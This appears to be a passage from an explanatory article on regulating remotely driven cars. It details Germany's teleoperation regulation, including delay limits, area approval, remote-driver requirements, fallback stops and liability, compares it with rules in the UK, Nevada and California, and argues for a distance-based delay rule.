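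The car must already have an ordinary road approval. The keeper must submit a safety concept, a cybersecurity concept and repair instructions. If the remote-driving system later changes, the keeper must report the change, and the car must stay off public roads until the KBA agrees to it. The car also needs an inspection every six months.

The delay limit is easy to misread as 200 ms for the video alone. It is actually 200 ms for the video and the driver's commands together, so a system with 170 ms of glass-to-glass latency has 30 ms left for commands. The limit isn't absolute either. Above 200 ms, the desk must warn the driver and display a lower speed, at which the car travels no farther during the delay than it would have at 200 ms:

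adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 s ÷ measured delay

At 50 km/h and a delay of 250 ms, the adjusted speed is 40 km/h. If the delay is still 250 ms when the car reaches 40 km/h, the system has to recalculate from that speed, which gives 32 km/h, then about 26 km/h, and so on. Under a literal reading of the rule, a car can keep driving through a short disturbance, but a constant delay of 250 ms gradually slows it almost to a halt.

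Command delay is measured only until the command reaches the brakes or steering, so it excludes the time they take to respond. Only about 225 ms of the Luxembourg test car's 499 ms total control delay would count under the German definition. At 50 km/h, the car's driver would at first have to slow to about 44 km/h.

Remotely driven cars may go no faster than 80 km/h. They may use the autobahn if they have a lane-keeping system, so a company could legally drive the whole example trip remotely, provided its approved area included the highway. At 80 km/h the trip would take 22.5 minutes instead of 21. The driver studies covered speeds much lower than the law allows.

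### Approval for the streets

The keeper next applies to the state authority responsible for the operating area. The application must map speed limits, slopes, level crossings, danger spots, and places such as kindergartens, schools, nursing homes and hospitals. It must also show the mobile coverage and bandwidth, and how the company measured them.

The authority checks tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings for poor signal. It must also have the car's fallback tested under real conditions in the area. This is sensible because a stop that works on a test track may be dangerous on a busy street. The authority can require a safety driver for a period, or forbid the company to carry passengers or goods.

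Remote driving in the area must not put people at considerably more risk than ordinary local traffic does. This resembles the third test for a substitute, that it be at least as safe as human driving. But the regulation sets no crash rate or minimum trial distance, so each state authority has to decide how much evidence is enough.

In its analysis *Germany*, the law firm Bird & Bird expects the approved-area requirement to restrict remote driving considerably, especially for long-distance freight. A truck route through several states could need approval from each of them.

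### The control center and the driver

The control center and the remote driver must be in Germany, and the driver's desk can't be mobile. The desk must show a forward view at least 210 degrees wide and play sound from around the car, which the driver can't switch off. The screen has to display the stopping distance, including the distance added by delay. The driver must take a breath test for alcohol before each shift. During the drive, the system monitors the driver's attention, and the car stops if the driver leaves the desk or ignores a warning.

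Remote drivers must be at least 21 and have held a European license for the type of vehicle for three years without a break. They must be as physically and mentally fit as drivers who carry passengers are required to be, and have no more than three penalty points. They may drive only one vehicle at a time, so a remote taxi service needs a driver for every taxi being driven, which makes it expensive.

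The keeper must also employ the drivers directly. Bird & Bird point out that a private owner therefore can't hire an outside company to drive the car home after a party. Kia's trial in South Korea, which divides the work among three companies, might need a different structure in Germany.

The regulation is much less strict about testing skill. Drivers have to attend training on subjects including delay, motion sickness and communication with the police, but they don't have to pass an independent exam. *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*, a report published by the federal road research institute, recommended a theory and practical exam with an examiner who hadn't trained the candidate, and a license valid for at most five years. The final rules make the keeper responsible for training its own drivers and checking them regularly, although it has a commercial interest in putting them to work.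 Given how long Vay's trainees took to improve, an independent exam would probably do more for safety than the three-year license rule.

### What the car must do by itself

The car must detect a lost connection, a failure in any system it needs for driving, and the edge of its approved area. After a lost connection or a failure, it must reach a minimal risk state by itself without endangering other road users. The regulation defines that state as standing still, in as safe a place as possible, with the hazard lights on. The remote driver may resume driving only after someone has identified and fixed the cause. Passengers must have a button that triggers the same kind of stop.

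This sounds like the on-board stopping system that Brettin and colleagues proposed, but the regulation also permits the car to use functions below Level 3 for the maneuver. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, another law firm's analysis, gives braking with the hazard lights on as an example of a safe response. A straight-line stop needs only simple equipment, but the simulations of following drivers suggest it can endanger the driver behind. The KBA therefore must decide whether such a stop meets the requirement, which will determine how much self-driving technology a German remote-driving company has to build.

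### Who pays after a crash

A vehicle's keeper is liable for injury and damage even if nobody made a mistake. The only general exception is force majeure, which normally doesn't cover technical defects. A lost connection would probably be treated like a defect, because the company chose to depend on the network.

Under German law, a remote driver counts as the car's driver and is liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. A remote driver whose video froze could use the car's stored data to show this. A Level 4 technical supervisor is liable only if the injured person proves that the supervisor was negligent. In either case, the injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product.

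CMS describes the operator of the remote-driving system as the keeper, but the regulation doesn't equate the two, and they could be different companies. Industry groups wanted to change this division of duties. In its lobbying entry *Ausgestaltung Teleoperiertes Fahren in Deutschland* (2024), the digital industry association Bitkom asks for a separate legal role for the operator. That would help a car-sharing company that buys the technology and can't judge it as well as its supplier.

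Some of a driver's ordinary duties assume that the driver is in the car. Bird & Bird ask how a remote driver is supposed to put out a warning triangle or wait at the scene of a crash. The regulation requires the keeper to explain in its safety concept how it will handle such duties, but doesn't prescribe how.

### A five-year trial

The regulation expires on November 30, 2030. Until then, each keeper must commission independent research on road safety, the effects on remote drivers, and whether the rules make sense. Interim reports are due every year, and the final report is due 36 months after the car's registration. For a car registered in 2028, that would be after the regulation expires.

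The keeper must immediately send the KBA the data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after a lost connection, near miss, crash or minimal risk maneuver. This data could be the most useful result of the trial. The KBA could use it to work out how often connections fail, which Vay has not published, and may share data with universities.

The regulation's legal basis is disputed. It rests on a clause meant for experiments, which the conference of German transport ministers called unsuitable in October 2024, according to Bird & Bird. The law firm also questions whether the rules prevent risks to road safety, as the clause requires, because of delays and transmission errors.

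Before the regulation, companies needed individual exemptions. Vay received one in Hamburg in December 2022 and used it to drive a car on a fixed public route without a safety driver. Such exemptions remain possible until the end of 2026, after which the new regulation takes priority. Vay welcomed the regulation, under which it intended to launch commercially in Germany. It is unclear whether any company had obtained both approvals by December 2026.

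Level 4 services are also at an early stage in Germany. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reports that MOIA was offering free rides in July with safety operators on board. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) announces mapping and manual driving in Munich, with public rides planned for late 2027. Estonia has moved faster. It allowed the start-up Bliq to run remotely supervised cars with nobody behind the wheel, the first such approval in an EU country, according to Tech.eu's *Bliq.ai wins approval for fully driverless road operations in Estonia* (2026). Bliq had about a dozen cars at the time.

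### The United Kingdom, Nevada and California

**The United Kingdom** has no equivalent of the German regulation. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published advice on remote driving in 2023. It found that no law expressly bans an empty, remotely driven car, but that the legal position is uncertain. It recommended that companies get special permission before removing the safety driver, and that the government ban remote driving from abroad. Under its proposals, a remote driver would be responsible for bad driving but not for a failed connection, and victims would get compensation without having to prove fault.

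Self-driving cars are covered by the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a car isn't driving itself if someone is monitoring it to intervene immediately, so a company can't avoid the remote driving question by having staff watch each car. The Act allows cars with nobody on board responsible for driving, as long as they run under a licensed operator. The government sets the operator's detailed duties by regulation. When a self-driving car causes a crash, an earlier law makes the insurer pay victims first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. In 2025 the government planned early taxi pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027.

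**Nevada** lets both remotely driven and driverless cars travel empty, as the services in Las Vegas show. Its automated vehicle statute mainly covers cars that drive themselves, and it does not include Germany's limit on delay or Germany's requirement that the remote driver be in the country. Without these rules, a company is free to design its own system, but the public depends more on the company's judgment and on lawsuits after a crash. Under ordinary negligence law, someone injured through a remote driver's mistake can generally sue both the driver and the employer.

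**California** allows empty driverless cars with a permit, but the DMV can restrict a permit quickly, as it did when it banned Waymo from driving on freeways. The state defines an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Cars that only a remote driver can drive don't meet that definition, so a driverless permit wouldn't cover a service like Vay's. Using agents abroad to advise cars was evidently possible in February 2026, when Waymo had agents in the Philippines and a large fleet in California. Permit holders need $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover. Since July 2026, the police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Civil claims still depend on ordinary negligence and product liability.

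American states traditionally regulate drivers while the federal government regulates vehicles, and remote operation involves both. Senator Markey announced a federal bill on remote operators after questioning the seven companies. An announced bill isn't binding, so a company planning a service has to start with the state's rules.

### Should the limits be fixed?

Supporters of strict rules can point out that a remote driver does a dangerous job out of the public's sight. If the driver is in the same country, the police can question them and regulators can inspect the desk without another government's help. A fixed limit on delay is also easy to check, and a company left to set its own might choose one that suits its equipment. The concerns Markey's office raised about Waymo's agents abroad would apply even more strongly to people who steer the car.

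In a lobbying entry on the 2024 draft, the German car industry's association opposed prescribing particular technologies and asked for looser driver requirements, type approval for whole models and separate approval for control centers (VDA, 2026). The final regulation still ties the control center to the car's approval, so a company can't get one center approved once and use it for every model.

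The fixed delay limit can produce odd results. A car at 30 km/h with a delay of 250 ms must slow down, although it travels only 2.1 m before a command arrives, while a car at 80 km/h with a delay of 200 ms travels 4.4 m and may continue. The rule also doesn't count the time the brakes and steering take to respond. A system with 190 ms of counted delay and actuators that need 270 ms passes, while one with 230 ms of counted delay and actuators that need 50 ms has to slow down, although it responds 180 ms sooner overall.

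A better rule would limit how far the car travels during the total control delay, with a stricter limit where people may step into the road. Regulators would still have a number to check, and a company could meet the limit with a faster network, faster brakes or a lower speed.

Vague rules can also block safe designs. DSLV's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024), from the German freight forwarders' association, objected that the draft required the KBA to revoke a license whenever it couldn't rule out a danger to life. No vehicle could meet that standard. The final text in the Bundesgesetzblatt still contains such a clause for the vehicle license. The clause for the operating area is more reasonable, since it refers to danger beyond the normal risk of local traffic. The KBA is unlikely to revoke every license, but investors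 may hesitate to pay for a fleet that could lose its license if the authority read the clause literally.

Rules on location and delay make less sense for remote advice than for remote driving, and they probably would not have prevented the school bus mistake in Austin. Regulators could instead require advisers to be trained in local road rules and tested on the decisions they will make.
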